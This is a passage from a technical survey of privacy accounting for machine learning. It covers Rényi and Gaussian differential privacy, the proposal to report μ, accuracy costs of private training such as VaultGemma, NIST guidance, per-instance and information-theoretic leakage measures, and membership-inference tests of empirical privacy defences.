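where E is the average over outputs y of M(D). Higher values of α give more weight to outputs that are much likelier with the record than without it. For any fixed α, the values of ρ for successive steps add up. The usual formula then converts the total to

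ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1),

and the analyst picks the α that gives the smallest ε.

This conversion still overstates ε. For a single release in which the standard deviation of the noise equals the largest effect a record can have, ρ = α/2 for every α. At δ = 0.00001, the smallest ε the conversion gives is 5.30, at α ≈ 5.8, but the exact value is 4.38. Later versions of the formula remove only part of this error.

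**Numerical accountants** avoid this loss by computing the distribution of the total privacy loss to any desired accuracy. They give the smallest δ for every ε, a function called the privacy profile. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) treats the results as exact apart from rounding. The calculation is also fast. Gomez and colleagues took a few seconds on a laptop to repeat an analysis of the US census's main privacy algorithm that had previously taken more than nine hours on 96 processors.

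These figures are exact for an attacker who sees every step of training. Privacy audits try to determine whether the figures overstate what a weaker attacker can learn.

### What ε means for an attacker

The inequality behind privacy audits also works in the other direction. Once ε is known, it limits how many members an attacker can find:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit,

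TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR).

Differential privacy sets two upper bounds on the share of members an attacker can identify at a given false positive rate. Both must hold, so the lower one is the limit. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than about 0.27% of members.

The guarantee can also limit how far an attacker's belief about one person changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the record was in the training data, after the attacker sees the model, are

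posterior odds = prior odds × Pr[model | record in] / Pr[model | record out].

If δ = 0, the last ratio is at most e^ε, so the posterior odds are at most e^ε times the prior odds. The attacker's outside knowledge goes into the prior odds, and the limit holds whatever those odds are.

Suppose an attacker believes there is a 1% chance that a neighbour took part in a cancer study. The prior odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. At ε = 8, they can rise to at most 2,981 to 99, or 97%. The table gives the limits for other values of ε, with δ = 0.

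| ε | Highest probability after starting at 1% | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |

The limits are strong up to about ε = 2 and nearly useless at ε = 8 if only ε is known about the algorithm.

A positive δ weakens the limit on belief, because rare outputs can exceed it. The NIST draft gives the extreme example of an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes all of that person's data. Each person has a 1/n chance of exposure, so the algorithm can satisfy the definition if δ is at least 1/n. Developers therefore usually set δ well below 1/n. DP-SGD does not fail in this way, and its δ describes the thin tail of the normally distributed noise.

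### What a single pair leaves out

An algorithm satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, so a developer who publishes only one pair omits most of what the proof established.

The **trade-off curve**, which gives the lowest miss rate any attacker can reach at each false positive rate, keeps all of it and is equivalent to the whole privacy profile. For many algorithms, it closely follows a curve with a single parameter, μ. This is the curve for an attacker who sees one random number and must decide whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. An algorithm satisfies **Gaussian differential privacy** with parameter μ if detecting a record is always at least as hard as this. The highest possible true positive rate is then

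TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The worked example of LiRA had this form, with μ = 2. Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 2 guarantees that, at the same false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack on any record exceeds the 13.8% true positive rate in that example.

The release with ε = 4.38 at δ = 0.00001 has μ = 1. Suppose its developer publishes only the pair. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a reader can calculate that an attacker might find

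e^4.38 × 0.001 + 0.00001 ≈ 8.0%

of members. With the full curve, Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09, so the limit is Φ(−3.09 + 1) = Φ(−2.09), or 1.8%. The pair overstates the risk by a factor of more than four, and the factor is nearly nine at a false positive rate of 1%.

| False positive rate | Limit from the pair | Limit from the full curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 79.8% | 9.2% |
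| 10% | 98.9% | 38.9% |

If half the candidates are members, the pair allows an attacker to be right 98.8% of the time, but the curve allows only 69.1%.

The difference arises because each (ε, δ) pair is exact for only one part of the curve. The same release also satisfies ε = 2.59 with δ = 0.005, which gives the correct limit of 1.8% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Few developers would publish this second pair, because a δ of 0.005 looks alarming.

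The choice of δ also makes published values of ε hard to compare. According to Gomez and colleagues, a Gaussian algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31). Developers often set δ according to the size of the dataset, so it can differ between papers.

### The proposal to publish μ

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report μ. The developer computes the exact trade-off curve with a numerical accountant and finds the smallest μ whose curve indicates no more privacy than the exact one. This μ is always a valid guarantee, unlike the approximations in some earlier work, which could make an algorithm look more private than it was. Readers can compare μ across papers and datasets.

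They test the idea on an image classifier that other researchers trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Those two values alone would allow an attacker with a false positive rate of 10% to find more than 99.9% of members, but the exact limit is 61%, which corresponds to μ = 1.57.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, μ = 1.57 limits an attack's true positive rate to 6.4%, while the (ε, δ) pair gives almost no limit. LiRA found 8.4% of members at that false positive rate on an ordinary model trained on the same image dataset. The two figures are not directly comparable, because LiRA's is an average over records and the limit applies to even the most exposed record. Still, the guarantee at ε = 8 is much more informative than e⁸ ≈ 3,000 suggests. For an algorithm with this μ, an output strong enough to raise an attacker's suspicion of membership from 1% to 97% would occur only about once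 in 100,000 training runs.

A trade-off curve also limits attribute inference. If an attacker could guess a patient's genotype correctly 10% of the time without the model, then μ = 1 limits the success rate with the model to 38.9%, the same figure as for membership inference at a 10% false positive rate.

A single μ does not suit every algorithm. Randomised response that gives the true answer 75% of the time has ε = ln 3, so an attack with a 0.1% false positive rate has a true positive rate of at most 0.3%. The smallest valid μ for it is 1.35, which would allow a true positive rate of 4.1%. Some algorithms that satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy only because δ is positive, such as one that publishes a random person's data, have no finite μ.

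Gomez and colleagues therefore check how well μ fits by measuring how far the exact curve would have to move down and to the left to lie below the reported one. If the distance is less than 0.01, μ overstates the best attacker's membership advantage by at most two percentage points. For the image classifier the distance was about 0.001, compared with 0.217 for the single pair. If μ fits badly, they recommend publishing the curve, the privacy profile or the tightest other guarantee available, alongside the usual ε. As a rule of thumb, μ fits well when σ is at least 2 and training has at least 400 steps.

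*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the 2020 US census, says it is a mistake to believe that one number must summarise the guarantee, and shows how to tailor the limits to the inference an attacker wants to make. Publishing the whole curve would serve readers who want this detail. For a regulator who has to set a limit, μ is more convenient, but someone still has to decide what value is acceptable. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses that decision.

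### What private training costs in accuracy

Clipping and noise make models less accurate. Gomez and colleagues reprint the results of De and colleagues (2022) on CIFAR-10.

| ε, with δ = 0.00001 | Accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |

According to Modi and colleagues, the best models trained without privacy guarantees exceed 99% accuracy. They add that after a decade of research, no algorithm offers a better combination of accuracy and proven privacy than DP-SGD.

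Pretraining on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, removes most of the loss, but the guarantee then covers only the CIFAR-10 images, not those in ImageNet. This is acceptable if the pretraining data is harmless. *VaultGemma* (2025), in which Google describes a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, warns that calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private can create a false sense of security.

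Another way to recover accuracy is to protect less of each record. Rao and colleagues reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 by protecting the images and treating their labels as public. This suits a dataset whose labels are already known, but in a medical dataset the label may be a diagnosis that needs protection.

Language models also perform much worse when trained with formal privacy guarantees. VaultGemma has one billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized Google model trained without such a guarantee. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, the scores were 39.1% and 61.0%. VaultGemma also used an older architecture and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google estimates that current private training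 produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma also generates a higher share of inaccurate facts than every non-private Gemma model in its comparison.

Making fine-tuning private can also greatly reduce a language model's accuracy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 79.5% without privacy, 48.3% at ε = 8 and 46.2% at ε = 3, on a task where guessing gives about 33%. Most of the loss came from making the training private at all. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 lowered accuracy by only another two points, so a developer in this position gains little by choosing the weaker guarantee.

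### Compute and batch size

The loss of accuracy also depends on the developer's computing power. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives a minimum amount of noise for good privacy in its setting. With batches of 128 images, even that minimum cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 80.1% to 40.4%. The classifier of De and colleagues that reached 81.4% used batches of 16,384, about a third of the dataset. The networks and amounts of noise also differed, so batch size does not explain the whole gap.

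Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its own AI chips, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences. To make such large batches feasible, it shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size, batch size and the number of training steps. They found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one for the same computation. Choosing the right division reduced the computation needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with their baseline settings. Beyond some point, more computation hardly improves the model unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a larger ε.

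DP-SGD makes the released model less accurate, whereas training 256 reference models for an attack test such as LiRA takes a lot of compute but doesn't affect the released model's accuracy.

### The choice between protecting a record and protecting a person

The developer must also choose the unit of privacy, or what counts as one record. The easiest choice is one row of the dataset, but one person may supply many rows. Near and colleagues use taxi trips as an example in the NIST draft. A guarantee for each trip can hide whether someone took a particular ride, but an attacker may still work out where a regular passenger lives.

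Protecting a whole person requires limiting how many rows each person contributes. The developer can keep at most k rows per person and discard the rest. Raising k preserves more data but requires more noise for the same ε.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts repeated sequences as separate records. Its training program could include a document up to seven times. Ignoring δ, the group privacy rule raises ε from 2 for one sequence to as much as 14 for seven copies. Facts about one person can also appear in many different documents, so a patient's name has strong protection if it appears on one obscure web page but may have almost none if it appears on thousands.

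Google could hardly have protected each person instead, because nobody knows which people wrote or appear in every document on the web. *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide to applying differential privacy to machine learning, says that differential privacy does not fully match people's expectations of privacy, partly because it is hard to find a suitable unit for text. An ε for a language model means little unless the developer also states the unit.

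### What NIST asks of anyone evaluating a guarantee

When NIST (2025) released the final version of its guidelines, it said they were meant to help organisations judge the promises "made (and not made)" when someone uses differential privacy. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid. The parameter ε is at the top, followed by the unit of privacy, then the correctness of the algorithm and its software. At the bottom are access control, the threat model and the way the organisation collects data. Each part depends on those below it, so an evaluator has to examine all of them. The details that follow come from the 2023 draft. NIST said the changes in the final version made the language more precise.

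The draft advises that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases. Its guidance is less certain for the values between 1 and 20 that many organisations use, and it warns that protection at the upper end may not be meaningful. On the CIFAR-10 figures above, a developer who kept ε at or below 1 without any pretraining would get a model with 57% accuracy.

The draft recommends comparing guarantees at a common δ, usually 0.00001. It recommends Rényi and Gaussian differential privacy over a bare (ε, δ) guarantee because they rule out an algorithm that occasionally publishes someone's data in full. Developers who convert to ε and δ should also publish the original parameters, so that others can repeat the conversion with a different δ. Gomez and colleagues later proposed something similar.

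Near and colleagues consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways, and recommend protecting each person by default. To check a weaker unit, the evaluator picks two possibilities that an attacker might want to tell apart, such as "this person rarely visits the clinic" and "this person visits every week". If the datasets for the two possibilities differ by more than one unit, the stated guarantee does not cover an attacker's ability to distinguish them.

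The draft tells developers to use well-tested software libraries instead of writing their own, because small errors can invalidate the proof. It also points out that a guarantee for the finished model does not protect the raw data. If intruders steal a hospital's patient files, those patients lose their privacy even if the hospital trained its model at ε = 1.

An outsider can check these points only if the developer discloses them. According to *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), the public learns about real deployments of differential privacy mainly from papers, blog posts and talks by the organisations that run them. In *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), NIST proposed a public database of these deployments, with descriptions contributed by the community.

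## The case for formal measures fitted to the data or the attacker

A standard differential privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* points out that this includes even an empty dataset, or one that contains a single record invented by the attacker. Some researchers keep a mathematical limit on leakage but drop part of this worst case, calculating the leakage for the dataset the developer actually has or for an attacker with realistic powers. The results usually look better than a standard guarantee and need less noise, but they cover fewer situations.

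### How one outlier can set the guarantee

Suppose a clinic holds the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and releases their sum plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 50. Removing a record lowers the sum by that record's value, so an attacker who knows the other four values must tell apart two normal curves whose means differ by that value. The record's own μ is this difference divided by the standard deviation, 50. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) gives the general formula for noisy sums.

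The record of 100 has μ = 2 and an AUC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The other records have μ between 0.02 and 0.08 and an AUC of 0.51 or 0.52, which is close to guessing. The average AUC is 0.60, well below the 0.92 for the patient most at risk.

A standard guarantee depends on the largest value anyone could have. If the clinic knows that no value can exceed 100, the guarantee is μ = 2 for everybody, which is 25 to 100 times too high for the other four patients. If values could reach 1,000, the guarantee would be μ = 20, even though nobody in the dataset has such a value. If values had no upper limit, there would be no finite guarantee.

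The clinic can fix this by clipping, as DP-SGD does with gradients. If it replaces every value above 5 with 5, no patient can have μ above 5/50 = 0.1. Clipping would also let the clinic reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 2.5, which gives a guarantee of μ = 2 again.

| | No clipping, noise 50 | Clipped at 5, noise 50 | Clipped at 5, noise 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the value 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
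| AUC for the value 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| AUC for the value 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| AUC for the value 4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| AUC for the value 100 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Average AUC | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Typical error in the sum (root mean square) | 50 | 107 | 95 |

Clipping lowers the sum from 110 to 15, and adding less noise does not recover the missing 95. If values cannot exceed 100, the first and last columns have the same guarantee of μ = 2, but the four ordinary patients are much more exposed in the last column. The main argument for giving each record its own number is that a single worst-case figure cannot show this difference.

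### Per-instance privacy and individual accounting

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) applies the usual (ε, δ) inequality to a single pair of datasets, the developer's dataset with and without a particular record. The standard ε is the largest per-instance ε over all pairs of datasets that differ by one record.

To illustrate the case for ignoring people outside the dataset, Wang gives the example of a government that adds noise to a township's average household income before publishing it. The noise could not hide the presence of the richest person on earth, but if that person lives elsewhere, it hardly matters that outsiders can tell.

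For linear regression, a record's ε depends on its leverage, which measures how unusual its inputs are compared with the rest of the data, and on the prediction error for that record when the model is trained without it. A patient with ordinary measurements and a predictable outcome therefore has a small ε. In Wang's simulation, the ε values for people in the dataset were less than a tenth of the standard ε.

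These figures still assume an attacker who knows every other record, so they tend to be too high for the dataset in question. They can be too low for another dataset. For example, if several patients with the same rare condition withdraw, the one who remains becomes an outlier, and the ε calculated before the withdrawals no longer applies.

A developer should not use the per-record figures to decide how much noise to add, because the amount of noise would then depend on private data. If the clinic set the standard deviation of its noise to half the largest value and published the result, 50, anyone could double it and learn that a patient had the value 100. Wang presents per-instance privacy as a way to analyse an algorithm, not as a replacement for differential privacy.

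Feldman and Zrnic found a way to use individual figures during training and still end up with a standard guarantee. They fix the record but take the worst case over all datasets that contain it. When gradient descent uses every record at each step, with clipping limit C and noise multiplier σ, a record with a clipped gradient g has a Rényi privacy loss of

ρ = α‖g‖² / (2σ²C²)

per step. Standard accounting charges every record as if its gradient had the maximum length C. A record whose gradient is only half as long really loses a quarter as much, so it could take part in four times as many steps on the same budget.

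Feldman and Zrnic's algorithm gives each record a privacy budget and drops the record when its budget runs out, while training continues on the others. The proof is difficult because each step's privacy loss depends on the results of earlier steps, whereas ordinary composition theorems need the losses fixed in advance. They proved that the losses can still be summed, so if no record exceeds its budget, the whole run satisfies Rényi differential privacy at that level.

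On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6% at ε = 0.3 with well-chosen settings, and it made no difference at ε = 1. With a clipping limit 1.5 times the best one, it raised accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 84.5% to 92.3%. The method is therefore most useful when a developer cannot tune the settings, for instance because the data stays on users' phones. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the same filter to boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one model.

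The method requires extra computation when a developer trains on small random batches, because benefiting from it means computing every record's gradient at every step. Feldman and Zrnic avoided this issue by training on the whole dataset at each step.

### Fisher information loss

An attacker may already know that a patient took part in a study and want to know the patient's genotype. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, measure how precisely an attacker could estimate the contents of a record. Fisher information is a standard statistical measure of how sharply the probability of an outcome changes when an unknown quantity changes slightly. Here the outcome is the released model and the unknown quantities are the values in the record. The Fisher information loss η is the square root of the largest singular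 value of the Fisher information matrix, and any unbiased estimate of a value in the record satisfies

variance ≥ 1/η².

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. If a developer adds normally distributed noise to a model's trained parameters, η is the largest rate at which the parameters change as the record's values change, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

In the five-value example, the sum rises by 1 when any value rises by 1, so the Fisher information loss η is 1/50 = 0.02 for every record. An attacker who knows the other four values can estimate the fifth with a standard deviation of 50 at best. The patient with the value 100 has the same η as everyone else, although that patient's presence is much easier to detect. A low Fisher information loss therefore does not guarantee protection against membership inference.

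In less simple models, η does vary between records. Hannun and colleagues trained linear and logistic models to tell apart two kinds of image, and found the highest values for odd-looking images and the lowest for typical ones. They also tried to infer a gene variant from a model that predicts patients' doses of the drug warfarin. Adding enough noise to bring the average η down to about 0.001 protected against both of their attacks with little loss in accuracy. They could also give every record the same η by reweighting the records during training. On a logistic model for CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars, this lowered accuracy only from 79.9% to 79.1%.

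If a developer releases k independently randomised models, each with loss η, the total loss is at most √k × η. Processing a model's output cannot increase its loss. But η limits the accuracy of unbiased estimates only, and an attacker with outside knowledge can use a biased one. Someone who knows that most of the clinic's values are below 5 can ignore the released sum, guess 2.5, and usually be off by much less than 50. That guess is not leakage, but the same attacker could combine outside knowledge with the model's output, so η can understate what an informed attacker can do.

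### Leave-one-out distinguishability

Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, compare the predictions of models trained with and without a record. They measure the statistical distance between the two distributions of predictions for a chosen query, mainly using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For two normal curves with the same standard deviation, the divergence is μ²/2. For the clinic's released sum, it is 2 for the patient with the value 100 and at most 0.0032 for the others.

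Measuring the distance directly means training many models. Ye and colleagues trained 4,500 small networks for one comparison, which took 100 GPU hours. Their alternative replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions follow a normal distribution given by an exact formula. A randomly initialised neural network approaches such a process as it becomes very wide. This calculation took 40 GPU minutes, and its results correlated strongly with the success of membership inference on real networks.

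This speed lets a developer compare designs before training them. Ye and colleagues found that networks with smooth activation functions, the simple functions applied to each unit's output, leak more than networks with the common ReLU function. They also found that an attacker usually learns most by querying the record itself or something very close to it. Despite the strong correlation, the result is not a limit on leakage, because a real network may leak more or less than its Gaussian process, and nobody can tell which from the calculation alone. The divergence is also an average over outcomes, so it can understate a small chance of complete exposure.

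### Mutual information and maximal leakage

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing an output reduces uncertainty about a secret, usually measured in bits. Information theorists have studied it more than any other privacy measure, according to *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues, 2024). To calculate it, an analyst needs the probability of each output for each possible secret and a prior distribution for the secret, which may be unknown. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) raises the more basic objection that mutual information does not reflect an attacker's chance of guessing correctly.

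Maximal leakage measures that chance. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can improve an attacker's probability of guessing the secret, or anything computed from it. With a finite number of secrets x and outputs y, it equals

ln Σ_y max_x Pr[y | x].

Two mechanisms show how these measures can give conflicting results. As before, randomised response has a 3/4 probability of correctly reporting whether a person is in a dataset. An all-or-nothing mechanism reveals the correct answer 19% of the time and otherwise returns "no answer". Suppose the person is equally likely to be in the dataset or not.

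| Measure | Randomised response | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Best attacker's accuracy | 75% | 59% |
| Maximal leakage | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst output | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| ε, with δ = 0 | 1.10 | infinite |

The two mechanisms are equal by mutual information. The all-or-nothing mechanism is safer by maximal leakage, although it exposes almost one person in five with certainty. Both measures average over outputs, so they can obscure a rare but complete loss of privacy for some people. Pointwise maximal leakage applies the idea of maximal leakage to each output separately, and the all-or-nothing mechanism is worse by that measure.

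Saeidian and colleagues pair it with a second measure for attackers who want to avoid wrong guesses. This measure, pointwise maximal cost, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can reduce the chance of error. Randomised response can halve that chance, from 50% to 25%, which gives a value of 0.69. The all-or-nothing mechanism can reduce it to zero, which gives a value of infinity. They proved that a mechanism satisfies local differential privacy, in which each person's data is randomised separately, exactly when both pointwise measures have a finite upper limit. Information measures that are strict enough to protect against rare exposure therefore come close to the definition they were meant to relax.

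Maximal leakage can still be useful when the outputs are simple. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2020) applies a version that measures leakage about single records to PATE, a method that splits the private data among many "teacher" models. The teachers vote on the label of each public example, PATE adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Each record can influence only one teacher. If 95 of 100 teachers agree, changing one vote is very unlikely to change the winner, but it might if the vote is 51 to 49. Saeidian and colleagues proved that stronger agreement means less leakage about any record. Their upper limit on leakage for an actual set of votes can be lower than the limit for all possible votes.

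The probabilities are much harder to obtain for a neural network, whose possible outputs are all the values its parameters could take. Wang and colleagues show that even their own variant, which protects one known secret, is NP-hard to compute in general, so no efficient method is known. They also note that the composition rule for ordinary maximal leakage requires outputs to be independent once the data is fixed. Training does not meet this condition, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Pointwise maximal leakage, however, has a composition rule for such sequences.

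### Guarantees against membership inference only

Another way to relax differential privacy is to keep the data general but weaken the attacker. Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, consider a developer who trains on a random half of a dataset. The attacker sees the result and must say whether a given record was in that half. The training method has parameter η (unrelated to Fisher information loss) if no attacker can be right about any record with probability above 1/2 + η. Every differentially private method satisfies this with

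η = δ + (1 − δ)/(1 + e^(−ε)) − 1/2,

or about 0.23 when ε = 1 and δ = 0. A patient can understand "at most 73% accurate" more easily than ε = 1.

The reverse does not hold, so a developer may be able to add less noise. Differential privacy requires noise in proportion to the most that one record could change the result. Izzo and colleagues instead add noise in proportion to how much the result varies between random halves of the data. They construct a dataset for which the largest possible change from one record grows exponentially with the number of records, while the variation between halves stays bounded. With 36 or more records, their method needs much less noise for almost any η.

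That dataset is artificial, and the method adds a lot of noise. In the plotted version, the noise is (6.16/η)² times the standard deviation of the result, or about 3,800 times at η = 0.1. For an average of values with known limits, ordinary differential privacy would usually achieve the same η with far less noise. Without a proven limit on the variation, a developer has to estimate it by training on many random subsets, and the guarantee is then only approximate.

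A limit on attack accuracy is also weak at low false positive rates, because it lets the true positive rate exceed the false positive rate by 2η. At η = 0.01 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker could find 2.1% of members, and 95% of the attacker's membership claims would be correct if half the candidates were members. Differential privacy with ε = 0.04, which gives the same η, would keep the true positive rate to about 0.104%. A method that published its whole training set in one run out of 50 would satisfy η = 0.01. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge the danger of rare revealing outputs and suggest screening for them before release.

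*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* limits the whole trade-off curve instead of a single accuracy figure. Its attacker can see the model's parameters and the average gradients used in training, but does not know the other training records and cannot plant any. The paper argues that this suits hospitals and banks, where few people can alter the records. Because the attacker does not know the other records, their gradients hide the target's gradient much as noise would. Even ordinary training therefore has a finite μ. For a typical record, one step with a batch of n records and d trainable parameters gives roughly

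μ ≈ √(d/n).

With 650 parameters and a batch of 500, μ is about 1.14. A CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper needed no added noise for any μ of 0.86 or above, so it kept its full accuracy. Gaussian differential privacy would have required noise for any finite μ.

The formula for a typical record understates the risk to an unusual one. The paper measures how unusual a gradient is by its squared length, scaled by the normal spread of gradients. If that figure is ten times the typical value, μ rises from 1.14 to about 3.6. Without a limit on this figure, there could always be a record unusual enough for an attacker to detect.

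The curve also pools everyone in the population. The paper argues that covering the whole curve protects the most vulnerable people, because they show up at low false positive rates. This works only if there are enough of them. One fully exposed person among 10,000 can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the true positive rate, which is negligible at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The guarantee of Izzo and colleagues avoids this problem because it holds for each record separately.

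Repeated releases are a problem for any guarantee that relies on the attacker's ignorance of other records. Suppose the clinic publishes the exact sum of its five values, 110, and later the exact sum without the last patient, 10. Someone who knows none of the values may learn little about that patient from either sum alone, but subtracting the second from the first cancels the other four values and leaves the patient's value, 100. Differential privacy avoids this by adding fresh noise to each release.

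Izzo and colleagues leave composition open. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* has a composition rule, but it assumes that each training step gives the attacker an independent sample. For five steps the rule gave μ = 2.54, while the paper's own attack did little better than after one step. The rule overestimated the leakage in that test, but the clinic's two sums show that dependence between releases can also help the attacker.

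### Applying the measures to large networks

Most of these measures become impractical as models grow. Fisher information loss requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter, which means a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Hannun and colleagues worked only with linear and logistic models and left other networks to future work. Wang's analysis covers some networks with smooth activation functions but not those with ReLU. The Gaussian process method instead uses a matrix with one row and one column per training record, which means 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

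A different problem with the membership-only curve is that its guarantee weakens as the number of trainable parameters grows. With a million trainable parameters and a batch of 500, the formula gives μ ≈ 45, which means no protection. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* trained at most 2,580 parameters in its experiments, in two cases by fine-tuning the end of an existing network. A developer can also keep the number small by fine-tuning only a final layer, but the guarantee then does not cover the records used in pretraining.

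Researchers are still working on approximations that need less computation. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) uses Fisher information to estimate how certain the strongest attacker could be about private data. It studies what a user's device reveals about the user's input when a network is split between the device and a server. It does not measure leakage of training records.

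Individual accounting scales much better because it needs only the length of each record's gradient, which DP-SGD already computes for clipping. It also keeps the standard guarantee for every record, so it is the easiest of these methods to recommend for a large network.

### Who may see a record's number

A high figure for one patient suggests that the patient is unusual, which may itself be private. Wang therefore advises the data holder to keep per-instance figures confidential, even from the people who contributed the data. Each figure depends on the whole dataset, so one patient's ε could reveal something about another's record.

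Individual accounting partly avoids this problem. Feldman and Zrnic take the worst case over all other records, so a person's privacy loss figure depends only on that person's record and on outputs already made differentially private. The developer can show the figure to that person without exposing anyone else, but cannot publish it.

The same choice makes it safe to drop records during training. If each figure depended on the whole dataset, removing one patient would change the other patients' figures and therefore when they reached their budgets. The patient's absence would then affect later steps even after the program had stopped using their record.

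*Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) shows how to release each person's privacy loss under differential privacy. The method applies to models trained by objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises. It calculates each privacy loss from the released model, and the paper reports losses orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case guarantee.

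## How much leakage attack tests miss

An attack test can find little leakage in a model that leaks a lot. The attack may be weak and miss evidence that a better one would use. The tester may also average over so many records that the score stays low, even though an attacker could identify a few people almost every time. Improving the attack does not fix the averaging problem, so it helps to know how much each problem contributes.

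The best evidence comes from tests of empirical defences, which are training methods meant to resist attacks without any formal guarantee. Their developers usually support them with attack tests alone. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr retested five of them on CIFAR-10:

- **HAMP** trains a model to be less confident. It also replaces the confidences the model returns with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
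- **RelaxLoss** keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, and a final model learns from their predictions. For each record, it uses only predictions from models that did not train on that record.
- **DFKD** trains a model on the private data and uses it to label synthetic images. The final model trains only on those images.
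- **Self-supervised learning** trains most of the network without labels and then adds a simple classifier. It is not explicitly a defence, but it shows how a standard attack can fail on an unusual training method. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

LiRA uses the model's confidence in the correct label to infer whether an example was in the training set. The HAMP defence scrambles that confidence, and LiRA identified only 2.1% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues designed an adaptive attack, which is one that exploits knowledge of how the defence works. Because HAMP does not change which class the model ranks highest, they ignored the confidences and recorded whether the model correctly classified each of 18 flipped and shifted copies of an image. They then used reference models to learn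 which patterns of correct and incorrect classifications indicate a member. This almost tripled the share of members found.

LiRA also measures the wrong quantity when a network learns without labels. SimCLR and MoCo train an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, to produce similar lists for altered copies of the same image. Copies of a training image should therefore get more similar lists than copies of a new image. An attack that measured this similarity found 23.6% of members against MoCo, while LiRA found 2.0%. Against SimCLR, it found about three times as many members as LiRA, which found 5.8%.

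Part of that increase comes from the attacker's access to the encoder, which the attack requires. An attacker who used the same idea but saw only the final classifier's output found 3.6% of members for MoCo and 7.1% for SimCLR. All these figures are averages over ordinary images, so none of the improvement comes from concentrating on exposed records.

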